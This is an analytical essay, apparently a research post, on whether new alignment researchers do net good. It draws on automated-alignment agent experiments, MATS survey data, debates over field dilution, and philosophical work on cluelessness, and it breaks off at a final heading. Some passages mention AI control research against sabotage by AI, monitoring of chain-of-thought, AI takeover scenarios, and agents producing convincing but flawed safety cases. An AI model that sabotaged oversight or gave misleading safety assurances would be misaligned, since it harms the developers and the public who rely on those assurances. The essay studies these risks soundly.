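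This clustering limits how well agents can replace independent attempts, which are especially valuable when a few large successes account for much of the progress. Agents can test hundreds of variations on known methods, but the largest successes may come from an approach that nobody has published. When Chen and colleagues made agents reject their less original ideas, the resulting methods scored as well or better on the benchmarks. In a broader behavioural test, the new method did much better on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy.

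They also tried a harder case, in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This measure covers only the ten faults, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

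### When nobody supplies the score

In all of these tasks, the agents had a score to raise. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested agents without one. It gave them the central questions from two unpublished papers on AI research generally, rather than alignment. For each question, an agent had six days, computing power for experiments and $3,000 of AI usage, and had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

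The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed hypotheses close to the original authors' own, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They finished early with more than half of their AI usage budget unspent, although the papers didn't meet their own standard for success.

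The agents could get criticism from AI reviewers. Across dozens of rounds, these reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they found many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. But the agents responded by adding caveats to their findings when they should have redesigned the research. In this case, knowing what to do about the problems was harder than finding them.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but companies have since released more capable models. The result is good evidence about what agents could do in mid-2026, but weaker evidence about what they will do by the time a newcomer finishes training.

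Many alignment questions are open-ended in this way. Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could fail even if the agents are honest and trying to help. Some alignment tasks have no clear test of success, and people are poor judges of the answers. Agents could produce a convincing case that the next AI system is safe, but the case could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a system they had failed to align, whereas if the research had found no solution, they would at least know that the problem was unsolved.

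### Does automation make the next person more or less valuable?

Two economic models lead to opposite answers because they assume different things about what AI leaves for people to do. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers an AI that can fully replace a human researcher, so the total number of researchers is the number of people plus the number of AI copies. If 600 people work alongside 60,000 equally good copies and λ is 0.5, one more person adds about a tenth as much progress as they would without the copies.

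*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides research into many tasks, of which AI can do a share a. If the tasks can't easily replace one another, the ones that only people can do hold up everything else. Even with unlimited computing power, L people can then do no more research than

L × (1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ))

people could do without AI. Here σ measures how easily one task can make up for another, and the paper uses a value of 0.61. The limit is therefore about 5.9 times L when AI can do half of the tasks and about 62 times L when it can do 80%. Because the limit is proportional to L, every additional person raises it. If λ is again 0.5, the next person adds up to 2.4 times as much progress as before when half of the tasks are automated, and up to 7.9 times as much at 80%.

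Automation can thus make people more valuable while some essential work remains for them, and much less valuable once none does. It's hard to tell how close alignment research is to that point. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the link between AI capabilities and real research effort the hardest part of its model to measure.

The experiments suggest that the effect of adding a researcher already differs from job to job. Someone who proposes training methods to reduce sycophancy scores is competing with agents that cost $4 an hour, while working out how to measure a fault that has no benchmark makes those agents useful. In the August experiment, the agents' methods didn't generalise when they optimised for just one benchmark, so they depended on people to choose a varied set and check that each test measured what it was supposed to. Wen and colleagues likewise think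 the main bottleneck is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations.

This could make alignment researchers harder to replace than capabilities researchers. Capabilities work usually has a score to improve, whereas the most worrying alignment failures may be rare, new or visible only after an agent has worked for days. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that automated alignment research will progress more slowly than automated capabilities research. A person who can turn a vague alignment problem into one that agents can work on would help close that gap.

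For the same reason, agents may increase a researcher's harmful side effects faster than the benefits. Suppose a person working alone would produce 10 units of alignment progress and 3 units of harm by advancing capabilities, and that agents multiply work with clear scores by five and other work by only one and a half. If all of the capabilities work has clear scores and none of the alignment work does, the person will produce 15 units of each, which is more output but no net good. If only the alignment work had clear scores, agents would increase the benefits faster than the harm.

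Checking results badly can also do harm. Suppose agents produce more safety research than the field can review, and a new person reviews 40 results a year, two of which contain serious hidden errors. Rejecting a flawed result prevents 10 units of harm, but approving one adds 6 units because developers then trust it. A reviewer who catches half of the flawed results does 4 units of net good a year on average, while one who catches a quarter does 4 units of net harm. The break-even rate is 37.5%. This leaves out the benefit of confirming that the other 38 results are sound. Choosing problems and judging results usually take experience, and the field is already short of people who can teach these skills.

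Even where AI agents will soon take over the work, a person who does it now may produce the results a year or two earlier. Earlier results help if other researchers can use them in the meantime, or if a company is about to deploy a system with a fault the work addresses. They are worth much less if they would sit unused until an agent could have reproduced them in a weekend.

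## What do newcomers work on, and can more of them make the field worse?

Most people who enter AI safety research seem to do experiments on current language models, and few graduates of the training programme MATS report taking capabilities jobs. Critics worry more about the newcomers who don't take such jobs. If most newcomers do research of little value, the field may lose its ability to tell good work from bad.

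### Where people work

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates how many full-time equivalents work on each research programme. The table lists the largest programmes and a few smaller ones.

| Programme | What researchers do | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Train models to give better outputs | Over 500 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out which algorithms a model uses | 100–200 |
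| Safeguards | Build filters and monitors around a model | Over 100 |
| Synthetic data | Train models on examples written by AI | 50–150 |
| Sparse coding | Break a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts | 50–100 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour | 10–100 |
| Control | Get useful work from a model that may be trying to sabotage it | 5–50 |
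| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Supervise strong models with weaker ones | 2–20 |

The figures are rough because Arb Research spent about two hours on each programme and one person can count towards several programmes. A commenter on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* also found that their own organisation's entry listed its papers under titles that don't exist, apparently made up by a language model. The review mostly covers work that researchers can already write papers about, so it probably misses some obscure projects.

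The largest programme consists mainly of the teams at most of the big AI companies that adjust models after their initial training. Those teams also make models useful to customers, so alignment and product development overlap most here. The headcount of about 600 technical staff includes only 85 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined, so Arb Research must be counting many people whom the headcount leaves out.

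Far fewer people work on theory. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the source of that headcount, lists eight people in active agent foundations groups and four at the Alignment Research Center, which also does theoretical work. These 12 people are about 2% of the 620 technical staff listed, although the list misses many academics.

Newcomers probably lean even further towards experiments. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that technical organisations strongly preferred "Iterators", people who can quickly run experiments within an established programme. Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, said in the discussion below his post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that MATS mostly trains Iterators and that its mentors have moved from theory towards experimental work.

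A MATS mentor thought a large majority of the projects at a recent poster session looked shallow, though few people can finish deep scientific work in three months. The mentor now looks for trainees who would be happy to spend the whole programme thinking, but trainees' careers benefit more from a finished project. One applicant with no technical background wanted to do that kind of thinking but struggled greatly to find a mentor who would allow it.

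### Is anyone working on superintelligence?

*PSA*, a short 2026 forum post by two people who work on AI safety, claims that almost nobody is working directly on how to align superintelligent AI. It lists as exceptions the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind, scattered academics and independent researchers, and probably a newly announced organisation called Sequent. It describes most of the rest of the field, including evaluations, control and policy, as indirect work.

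They later called their original title unnecessarily provocative and added that much or all of the other work also ultimately aims at aligned superintelligence. They also didn't think the field was necessarily making a mistake. Neither of them works on alignment.

One commenter counted a few hundred people doing direct alignment work, including people who study how training generalises, look inside models or find ways to supervise systems that are hard to check. The commenter expected many of their techniques to remain important as AI improves. Others doubted this, arguing that what works on current systems is little evidence of what will work on superintelligence, and that researchers who want results now will choose methods that depend on the model being weak.

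Part of the disagreement is about what the work has to achieve. Some people want techniques that would work on an AI of any ability. Others would settle for aligning the first slightly superhuman systems, which could then help align their successors. Much of today's experimental work might contribute to the second aim, but almost none of it to the first.

An agenda-blind estimate depends heavily on how many researchers do useful work. Suppose each of the 12 theorists does 10 units of good, and each of the 620 technical staff, theorists included, does 0.3 units of harm through side effects. If nobody else does useful work, the average net effect is about −0.11 units per person. If another 288 of the staff each do one unit of good, for 300 useful researchers in total, the average rises to about +0.36. People who agree on where newcomers go could therefore still disagree about whether adding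 one helps.

### How many go into capabilities?

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes. Of the 72 who replied, 78% were working on alignment or control, including 29% who were working independently. Only one (1.4%) reported working on capabilities.

That is probably an underestimate. In an appendix, MATS lists three alumni who chose the capabilities option, but two of them answered too late to be included in the statistics. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the initial training of a model on huge amounts of text, and one of those two also worked on alignment. The third helped start-ups meant to improve AI safety, so the capabilities label is imprecise. More importantly, 54% of alumni, roughly 85 people, didn't reply. If one in ten of them had gone into capabilities, the true share would be about 6%.

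Kidd later estimated that about 2% of alumni work on capabilities at the leading AI companies and about 80% work in AI safety, including 22% who do safety work at for-profit companies. A later MATS survey from the third quarter of 2025 can't confirm these estimates because it doesn't separate safety jobs from capabilities jobs. It also appears to place about 81% of 106 respondents at leading AI companies, far more than Kidd's figures imply. Successful alumni were more likely to respond, and the survey may have defined its categories differently.

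In a group of 100 alumni with Kidd's proportions, 58 do safety work outside for-profit companies, 22 do safety work at companies, two work on capabilities, and 18 have other jobs. Suppose, for illustration, that the 58 each do one unit of good, the two in capabilities each do five units of harm, and the 18 count as zero. The total is then +48 before adding the 22 at companies, so the group does net harm only if those 22 average more than about 2.2 units of harm each. On these assumptions, the value of company safety work affects the total much more than the few people who openly switch to capabilities.

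Even so, recruiting can backfire in individual cases. One person in the discussion with Kidd had spent much of 2018–2020 helping the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with recruitment workshops. Their clearest effect was on a participant who at first seemed uninterested in AI safety but decided to work on it. A few months later, that participant quit a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI, and has stayed there since.

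The recruiter still guessed that the workshops had done good overall, but called this kind of result "paradoxical impact". A single conversation can change someone's career, and the person who started it has little control over what happens next. Kidd replied that OpenAI had a better reputation among safety researchers at the time. He accepted that people may one day regret helping alumni join some of today's companies.

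### What does a typical researcher do to a field?

John Wentworth thinks a large influx of newcomers can damage a field even if none of them joins a capabilities team. He argues that the typical researcher determines which work becomes popular, because the best researchers are too few to do so. Before psychology's replication crisis, many bad studies became famous because the median psychologist didn't know enough statistics to recognise them, though the best psychologists did.

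Wentworth expects that if the government gave alignment research $100 billion a year, a figure another participant in the discussion proposed, people doing useless projects with "alignment" in the title would soon make up more than 90% of the field. They would review one another's papers and advise on grants. Their standards would become unrelated to usefulness, and might even work against it, since useful standards would show that their own work was useless.

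He thinks a little bad research does no great harm. It becomes a problem when good researchers can't find one another, when newcomers mostly learn from bad researchers, and when outsiders can no longer trust a randomly chosen expert. He compares this to a folk tale in which a farmer ties a ribbon to the tree that marks buried gold, but can't find the gold when he returns with a shovel because every tree in the forest now has a ribbon.

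Wentworth concludes that such funding would do at most a tenth as much good as simple multiplication suggests. He isn't sure whether it would help or harm if its effects on AI capabilities are ignored, but he is fairly confident that it would do harm once they are counted.

Wentworth's conclusion about capabilities depends on how large the side effects are. Suppose the field now does 10 units of good and money makes it ten times larger. If the good grew in proportion, it would rise by 90 units, but Wentworth's discount cuts that to 9 at most. If the field also does one unit of harm by advancing capabilities, and that harm grows tenfold, it rises by 9 units, so harms equal to 10% of today's benefits are enough to cancel the gain. If they are nearer 1%, as one of Conjecture's critics thought likely, the expansion still adds about 8 units, and Wentworth would need a much larger discount to show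 that the money does net harm.

### Testing the comparison with cancer

Wentworth's main example of wasted money is cancer research. Cancer treatments fail in clinical trials more often than treatments for other diseases, plausibly, he thinks, because politicians declared war on cancer and funded research blindly. He suggests that with a tenth of the money, the pass rate might return to normal and the benefits might stay roughly the same.

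The pass rate alone can't support this. Suppose 1,000 cancer trials produce 40 successful treatments, a rate of 4%, while the usual rate elsewhere is 12%. Running only 100 trials at the usual rate would produce 12 treatments, and producing 40 would require a pass rate of 40%. Cancer may also be harder to treat than most diseases. Wentworth himself notes that the trial figures don't show that most cancer research is useless.

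One participant in the discussion replied that even a very inefficient system achieves more than a few hobbyists, and that 300 perfectly coordinated people doing all the world's cancer research would produce far fewer results than the field does now. Wentworth accepts that cancer research has made steady progress, but he attributes this to clinical trials, which eventually show which treatments work. Alignment has no equivalent test, so he expects the same influx of money to do more damage there.

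Critics offered other fields as counterexamples. Machine learning is huge and much of its funding is public, yet it still makes good progress, perhaps because experiments produce results quickly and top conferences reject about three-quarters of submissions. France, which has many permanent, publicly funded research posts, has won 13 of 66 Fields Medals in mathematics, while the United States has won 15 with about five times the population.

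Both fields have reliable ways to catch mistakes. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, whereas an alignment paper can contain a valid proof that has nothing to do with real AI systems. The examples show that large public budgets needn't ruin a field, which weakens Wentworth's case against public money in particular, but they aren't evidence about what happens in a large field where nobody can check the results.

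Some alignment research, including much of interpretability, gives quick feedback. Wentworth agrees that this work can be a useful foundation, but he thinks the faults that might kill people are the ones that give no warning. If so, a field that rewards measurable progress will neglect them. Another participant doubted that private funders do much better, because he or she had observed them judging applications mostly on superficial markers.

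Wentworth was writing about an enormous, sudden expansion, and one extra person barely moves a median. The damage could still matter for an agenda-blind estimate. Suppose 400 people in a field can recognise good work and 200 can't, and that once the second group is in the majority, the loss of standards does 100 units of harm. Adding 200 people who can't recognise good work makes the groups equal and does no harm, but adding one more gives them a majority. Averaged over all 201 newcomers, the harm is about half a unit each, and none of them could have known who would be decisive. A real field would decline gradually, so the harm would be spread more evenly among the newcomers.

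A larger field can produce more good researchers even if a smaller proportion of its members are good. If 100 recruits include 20 with great potential, and 80% of those 20 find their way to important problems, the field gains 16 good researchers. If 1,000 recruits include only 100 such people, the field gains 80 at the same rate. But if most of the 1,000 learn from people working on unimportant problems, the rate might drop to 10%, and the field would gain only 10. So growth does harm only if it misleads people who would otherwise have done well.

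### Can a growing field keep its standards?

Kidd wants the field to grow 10- to 100-fold in eight years. Applications to MATS are growing by 80% a year from trainees and 120% from mentors, but the number of researchers it places is growing by only 25%. At that rate, it would grow about sixfold in eight years. A tenfold increase would take growth of about 33% a year, and a hundredfold increase about 78%.

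Kidd says he doesn't really understand the worry that growth dilutes quality. He argues that grantmakers and advanced programmes can keep their standards high, and that websites can moderate poor posts more strictly. He also thinks average quality might not fall, because most clever people don't yet work on AI safety. Even if it does fall, he expects more total impact. He acknowledges a conflict of interest, since expanding the field is his job.

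Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum where they were arguing. He replied that filtering doesn't work so easily, because the people a field turns away don't simply leave. Believing they deserve a place, they learn to imitate whatever selectors look for, and some press the field to lower its standards. He sees the same behaviour at elite universities. This makes it harder for everyone, including people who were never part of the selection, to tell good candidates from bad ones.

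Filtering also takes skilled people's time, as another commenter pointed out, and a selector with too many applications will overlook some good ones. The same commenter argued that newcomers absorb a field's knowledge only if the field grows slowly enough for existing members to pass it on. If a field grows by 25% a year and nobody leaves, a fifth of its members at the end of each year joined during that year. At 78% growth, the figure is 44%.

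Kidd answered that MATS had raised its bar with every programme for four years, and that he felt little pressure from rejected applicants. Habryka was astonished. He thought the median participant had been getting worse for several cohorts. He claimed that by the end of the programme, half the participants couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk.

Kidd disputed this, reporting that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. It accepted all its prospective mentors in 2022 and 27% for its winter 2026 programme. Kidd also reported that mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test had risen.

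Habryka said the fall in the acceptance rate was what he would expect, because if more people try to get in by looking like good candidates, a smaller share will succeed. A rising rate would have been evidence against him. Kidd agreed that the acceptance rate proved nothing by itself. The rate has since risen slightly, to 5.5% for summer 2026 (about 120 offers to some 2,200 applicants), but MATS had changed its selection process in the meantime.

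Habryka is right about this. A programme that takes 43 of 1,000 applicants has an acceptance rate of 4.3% whether 35 of the 43 are suited to the work or only 15 are. The other figures are better evidence, but they mostly measure something Habryka doesn't dispute. He suspected that ratings had risen because more mentors now want only machine-learning skill, and Kidd thought this was basically correct. Kidd considers the change an improvement, while Habryka thinks MATS is getting better at supplying workers to the companies responsible for the danger.

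Someone who attended both the fourth and eighth programmes guessed that quality had slipped slightly. They saw fewer outstanding people in the eighth, but also fewer very incompetent ones. Some participants seemed never to have thought about existential risk, although most were very concerned about it. Another commenter suggested an innocent explanation: the people who had cared about AI safety for years had already taken part in the early programmes.

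Neither side had followed alumni long enough to compare the value of their research. Kidd proposed a long-term comparison of several programmes, including SPAR, which is part-time and remote and takes about three times as many people as MATS. He would bet that SPAR's participants have much less impact on average. Such a study could show whether selectivity matters, but only if people agreed on how to judge the research.

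### Too few mentors

In the late-2025 interviews, MATS found that organisations' growth is limited by a lack of senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few people well, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore hire people who need almost no supervision, and rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust. This shuts out candidates who could have become good researchers with help.

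MATS has plenty of mentors, about 100 for every 120 trainees, and turns away nearly three-quarters of the people who apply to mentor. The shortage of supervisors comes after the programme, when graduates need jobs in which somebody will supervise them for years. The interviewees were also describing a shortage of good supervisors, and not everyone who volunteers to mentor is good at it.

A newcomer can make colleagues less productive without doing any harmful research. Suppose a senior researcher supervises four people who each produce one unit of work a year. A fifth person joins. Each of the five now gets less attention and produces only 0.75 units. The team's output falls from 4 units to 3.75, even though the newcomer seems to have added 0.75.

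The loss would be worth accepting if the newcomer later became a good mentor. If one newcomer in ten eventually supervises four extra people for five years, and each of those people produces one unit a year, the average newcomer adds two units later on, enough to offset eight years of the earlier loss. But if AI becomes dangerous within a few years, most newcomers won't have time to become mentors.

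The interviewees also expect demand for junior people who carry out other researchers' ideas to fall within two to five years, as AI takes over more of that work. Junior engineers often accept badly designed AI-written code that senior engineers would notice. Most of the technical organisations expect people who create new research programmes to become more valuable within two years. These changes favour the kind of newcomer that Habryka and the mentor at the poster session want more of, but such people are also the hardest to identify early.

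More money won't quickly produce more mentors. Many people in the field expect funding to grow a great deal over the next two or three years, partly through philanthropy linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. One forum writer fears that funders who are short of time will copy one another and choose polished proposals over unusual ones. Wentworth's prediction is similar, but it depends on the money coming from a government. The forum writer recommends small grants for unusual projects, grantmakers who each specialize in one area, and public reviews of what earlier grants achieved.

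Other roles may need people more urgently. The April 2026 review of the job market reported that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while those for managers, recruiters and other generalists often attract five or fewer. Its writers thought the return on additional researchers was falling, especially outside the top 10%. They had a reason to stress the shortage of generalists, because they were advertising a programme to train them, but such a shortage fits what the MATS interviewees said about supervision.

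### Ten newcomers

One newcomer in ten can determine whether the average newcomer helps or harms the field. Suppose that, of ten newcomers, six achieve nothing, three do one unit of good each, and one does two units of harm. The total is +1 and the average is +0.1. If the harmful one does four units of harm instead, and the other nine are unchanged, the average is −0.1.

Now suppose selectors can identify and turn away half of the people who would do harm. Each group of ten then does half as much harm on average, as the table shows. People turned away count as zero.

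| Harm done by the harmful newcomer | Average without screening | Average if half are screened out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| 4 units | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| 6 units | −0.3 | 0 |
| 8 units | −0.5 | −0.1 |

With two units of harm, screening doubles the average, which is as good as doubling the number of newcomers. With four units, doubling the number of newcomers would double the damage, while screening makes the average positive.

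Screening helps less if selectors make mistakes. If every ten newcomers cause two units of harm, turning away half of the harmful people prevents one unit. But if the selectors also reject one of the three useful people, they lose one unit of benefit and gain nothing overall. Harmful and useful newcomers may be hard to tell apart because the same ambition and technical talent can make a person's work very good or very damaging.

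For the same reason, choosing more skilful people may not help. Doubling each newcomer's effect, good or bad, would also double the average, so an average of −0.1 would become −0.2. MATS scored applicants to its summer 2026 experimental track on research skills (50%), technical ability (35%) and soft skills (15%). It adjusted the research skills score for relevant experience, and mentors made the final choices. The score had no separate term for whether a person's work was likely to do harm, so any screening for that had to come from the mentors or from the applicants' choice of project.

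The former participant suggested testing applicants, without internet access, on questions such as why an AI trained by trial and error might come to seek power. This would exclude people who had never thought about the danger and mainly wanted a line on their CV. But it might not have excluded the workshop participant who went to OpenAI, because that person had just become convinced that AI safety was worth working on.

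## Can the sign be known at all?

Nobody will ever observe whether a particular alignment researcher made the long-run future better, because the transition to advanced AI will happen once and nobody can rerun it without that person.

### Why the outcome won't settle it

If a recruit raised the chance that alignment succeeds from 50% to 50.003%, detecting the change with reasonable confidence would require comparing about two billion histories that include the recruit with about two billion that don't.

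One outcome would be weak evidence of whether even the field as a whole has helped. Suppose optimists think that 1,000 researchers have raised the chance of success from 50% to 60%, and pessimists think they have lowered it from 50% to 40%. If alignment succeeds, someone who gave the two camps equal odds should now think the optimists are 60% likely to be right, and if it fails badly enough, nobody will be left to learn from the result.

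Some smaller effects are easier to study, but we still can't observe what would have happened otherwise. Christiano and his critic both knew what had happened after ChatGPT's release, yet their guesses about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of it ranged from one week to 16 weeks.

The people who know a research programme best are usually paid to work on it, and their careers and friendships depend on its being worthwhile. Insiders would be too optimistic even if none of this affected their judgement. Suppose a programme has no net effect, and people estimate its value with random errors with a standard deviation of one unit. If everyone with a positive estimate joins and everyone else stays away, the insiders' average estimate will be +0.8 and the outsiders' −0.8. Agreement among alignment researchers that their work does good is therefore weak evidence, and so is agreement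 among people who turned the work down that it doesn't.

### Arguments that overturn other arguments

In his 2014 talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom described a hiker who is fine-tuning a route and deciding how much water to carry. The hiker then finds that the magnet in the compass has come loose, so the needle could be pointing anywhere. Bostrom calls a discovery like this a crucial consideration, one that would overturn a conclusion about where to direct one's efforts rather than just adjust it.

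Several such considerations can pull in alternate directions, which he calls a deliberation ladder. His example is whether to fund nanotechnology:

1. Fund it, because it could improve medicine, manufacturing and energy.
2. Don't, because armies or terrorists could use it to build new weapons of mass destruction.
3. Fund it, because somebody will develop it anyway and responsible people should get there first.
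4. Don't, because responsible people are already ahead, and more money would leave less time to prepare.
5. Fund it, because nobody will prepare seriously until a big project is under way, and a project that starts earlier will take longer to finish.
6. Oppose it, because superintelligence could remove the dangers of nanotechnology but not the reverse, so superintelligence should come first.
7. Don't oppose it, because making enemies of scientists would cost more influence than it gained.

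Bostrom saw no reason to think that the seventh step in his chain of reasoning was the last. The debate about alignment researchers has a similar chain. Their work helps, but it may also speed up capabilities, though others might have made the same advances anyway. Solving visible problems may also bring deployment forward. In Dai's argument, this makes good work harmful, unless leaders would have waited only a few weeks for those problems to be solved.

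He thinks lack of feedback is one reason for these ladders. Billions of people have tried to have healthy families and successful careers, so we know a lot about how to do both, but nobody has practice at improving the next billion years. On this view, even a secretary who sets up a mailing list for Oxford's computer science department might make the world worse in expectation, by helping AI arrive sooner.

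Bostrom still tentatively wanted AI to arrive a little more slowly and progress on controlling it to be faster. Controlling AI was one of his research group's main subjects. He also advised people to change their estimates less than a striking new argument seems to require, since another argument may follow.

A simple model supports this advice. Suppose k considerations remain undiscovered, and each independently has a probability q of reversing the sign without changing the size of the effect. The chance that today's sign will survive them all is

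½ × [1 + (1 − 2q)^k]

With q = 0.2, today's answer has an 80% chance of being right after one further consideration and a 54% chance after five. After five, a researcher who now looks worth +2 units would be worth about +0.16 in expectation, which is much less but still positive.

If q is above one half, the sign of the researcher's expected value depends on whether k is odd or even. With q = 0.8, the same researcher is worth about +0.26 if four considerations remain and −0.16 if five do. We can't estimate q from Bostrom's ladder. Every step on it reverses the one before, which might suggest a high q, but the ladder leaves out all the considerations that changed nothing.

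### Do the unknown effects cancel out?

The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which can change which children they conceive and therefore everything those children and their descendants do. These effects will almost certainly be larger than the benefit to the old lady, and they won't actually cancel out. If a million independent effects are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, their total will be about 800 away from zero on average.

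Greaves argues that the unforeseeable effects of an act like helping an old lady cancel in expectation. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. This is called simple cluelessness, and it gives no reason to change a decision.

Complex cluelessness arises when there are specific reasons to think that one act's less foreseeable effects will tend to be much better than another's, other specific reasons to think they will tend to be much worse, and it is unclear how to weigh the two sets of reasons. For example, a charity that distributes bednets against malaria saves children's lives, which affects the size of the population. There are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments aren't symmetric, so nothing justifies treating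 the two sides as equally strong.

Hiring an alignment researcher has effects of both kinds. The researcher will hold up traffic and change who gets born, and those effects cancel in expectation, as they do for the old lady. The disputed effects do not cancel this way. The researcher might publish a technique that makes AI more profitable, and there is no equally plausible story in which leaving the post empty produces the same technique. The chance that the researcher trains a brilliant student also has no equal harm to offset it.

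So the case meets the first two of Greaves's conditions. It meets the third less clearly, because people can weigh some of these reasons against each other. For example, a break-even rate compares lost days with knowledge gained. But its inputs vary at least tenfold, and it doesn't cover what people will do with aligned AI. The third condition therefore seems to hold for the total effect, though not for every part of it, which makes this a case of complex cluelessness.

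Greaves is cautious about how much this matters, because decisions about going to war, taking a job, having children or giving up caffeine have the same structure, and people who can't make any of them seem to have a psychological problem rather than a philosophical insight. Perhaps someone paralysed by doubts about charity is making the same mistake. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues instead that the distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. If that is right, even the effects of delaying traffic could be a problem, but the problem would apply to every act and not especially to hiring researchers.

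### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni reaches a more radical conclusion in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025). He argues that the impartial good of all beings whose welfare matters, however distant, gives us no reason to prefer any strategy to another.

He calls the source of the problem unawareness. There are possible outcomes that nobody has thought of, and others that people know only as vague categories. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers both a future in which an AI turns everything it can reach into paperclips and one in which it leaves humanity 1% of the accessible universe. To estimate the value of that category, someone has to decide how likely each version is, and the evidence doesn't determine those probabilities.

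DiGiovanni therefore uses imprecise credences, which are sets of probabilities in place of single ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher will do either 5 units of good or 5 units of harm, and that the evidence is compatible with any probability of good, p, from 40% to 70%. The expected value is

5p − 5(1 − p) = 10p − 5

which runs from −1 to +2. On his rule, hiring the researcher is better than not hiring them only if every reasonable probability gives a positive result, and worse only if every one gives a negative result. Neither is true here, so the two options are incomparable.

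This differs from a tie, where a guaranteed extra benefit of 0.1 units from hiring would make hiring the better option. Here, the same benefit only shifts the range to between −0.9 and +2.1, so the sign is still undetermined.

DiGiovanni applies the method to research on AI control, which guards against sabotage by AI systems. The table shows one of his comparisons, with values on an arbitrary scale. The two right-hand columns differ only in how good a future governed by relatively benevolent humans would be.

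| What happens | Change in probability | Higher value | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and colonises space | −0.020 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans colonise space | +0.010 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans colonise space | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected effect of the research | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

He says he made the numbers up, because nobody has grounds for more precise ones. The comparison shows what follows if such ranges are reasonable, but it can't show that they are. Many people will reject valuing a future controlled by a rogue AI at 0.7. If that future is worth zero, the research has a positive effect in both columns, +0.0198 and +0.0018.

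Another of his comparisons is harder to dismiss. It counts an AI takeover as worth zero, so even someone who values the future in an ordinary way can be unsure of the sign. In one version, control research lowers the chance of a takeover by half a percentage point, and the expected effect is +0.0005. In the other, it raises the chance by half a point, perhaps by making companies complacent, and the expected effect is −0.0045.

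DiGiovanni argues that we can't simply infer what the undiscovered considerations are like from the known ones, because the known ones are a biased sample. People who want to act may think more readily of reasons for acting, while cautious people think of dangers, and everyone depends on what their friends happen to discuss. A commenter on his work replied that we should correct for any bias we know about and carry on. DiGiovanni responded that we have evidence of biases in several directions and no clear way to combine it.

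### Use a best guess anyway

Many people would simply pick a probability. Greaves describes a sceptic who holds that a rational person settles on some probability, by whatever means, and then decides by ordinary expected value. Soares has similarly argued that every decision is a bet, so people must turn their uncertainty into probabilities when they act.

There is also a technical argument for doing so. Suppose a funder regards hiring a researcher and not hiring one as incomparable. The funder might agree to swap the first for the second, and later swap the second for hiring the same researcher with a slightly smaller budget. Each swap looks permissible, but together they leave the funder worse off than at the start. DiGiovanni objects in *Cluelessness* (2026), a later summary of his views, that this argument needs a further principle, roughly that people should ignore their earlier choices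 when making later ones. A funder who remembers the original offer can refuse the second swap.

He also thinks that having to choose doesn't give us a reason to believe one option is better. A person at an unmarked fork has to go left or right, but they still have no reason to believe the left-hand road is shorter.

The main problem with this reply is that the answer can depend on an arbitrary choice. Suppose the probability of good in the earlier example ranges from 40% to 60%. The average is 50%, which makes the researcher's value zero. Averaging the odds of good against harm instead, 2:3 and 3:2, gives 13:12, which is a probability of 52% and a value of +0.2. Averaging the odds of harm against good gives a probability of 48% and a value of −0.2. All three methods give the two ends of the range equal weight.

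That drawback isn't always serious. With the original range of 40% to 70%, the three methods give +0.5, +1 and about +0.1, so all three support hiring. Someone who uses best guesses can compare methods like this to check whether a decision depends on the method, and be more careful only when it does.

Others defend best guesses because forecasters' records suggest that our intuitions are at least slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni doubts that success at forecasting politics a year ahead says much about effects across the whole future. It is hard to say where guesses stop being trustworthy, though, and *The Train to Arbitraryland*, an entry in a competition for critiques of his argument, presses this point. DiGiovanni places the limit where a comparison starts to depend on arbitrary choices about missing details, and thinks that promoting the good of everyone is clearly beyond it.

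Forecasting whether a company will delay a release seems to be within that limit, while comparing two civilisations a million years from now is probably beyond it. The sign of a researcher's impact depends on both judgements. Someone who thinks that survival is better than extinction, and that this settles most of the comparison between civilisations, has much less to guess.

### Set aside what nobody can judge

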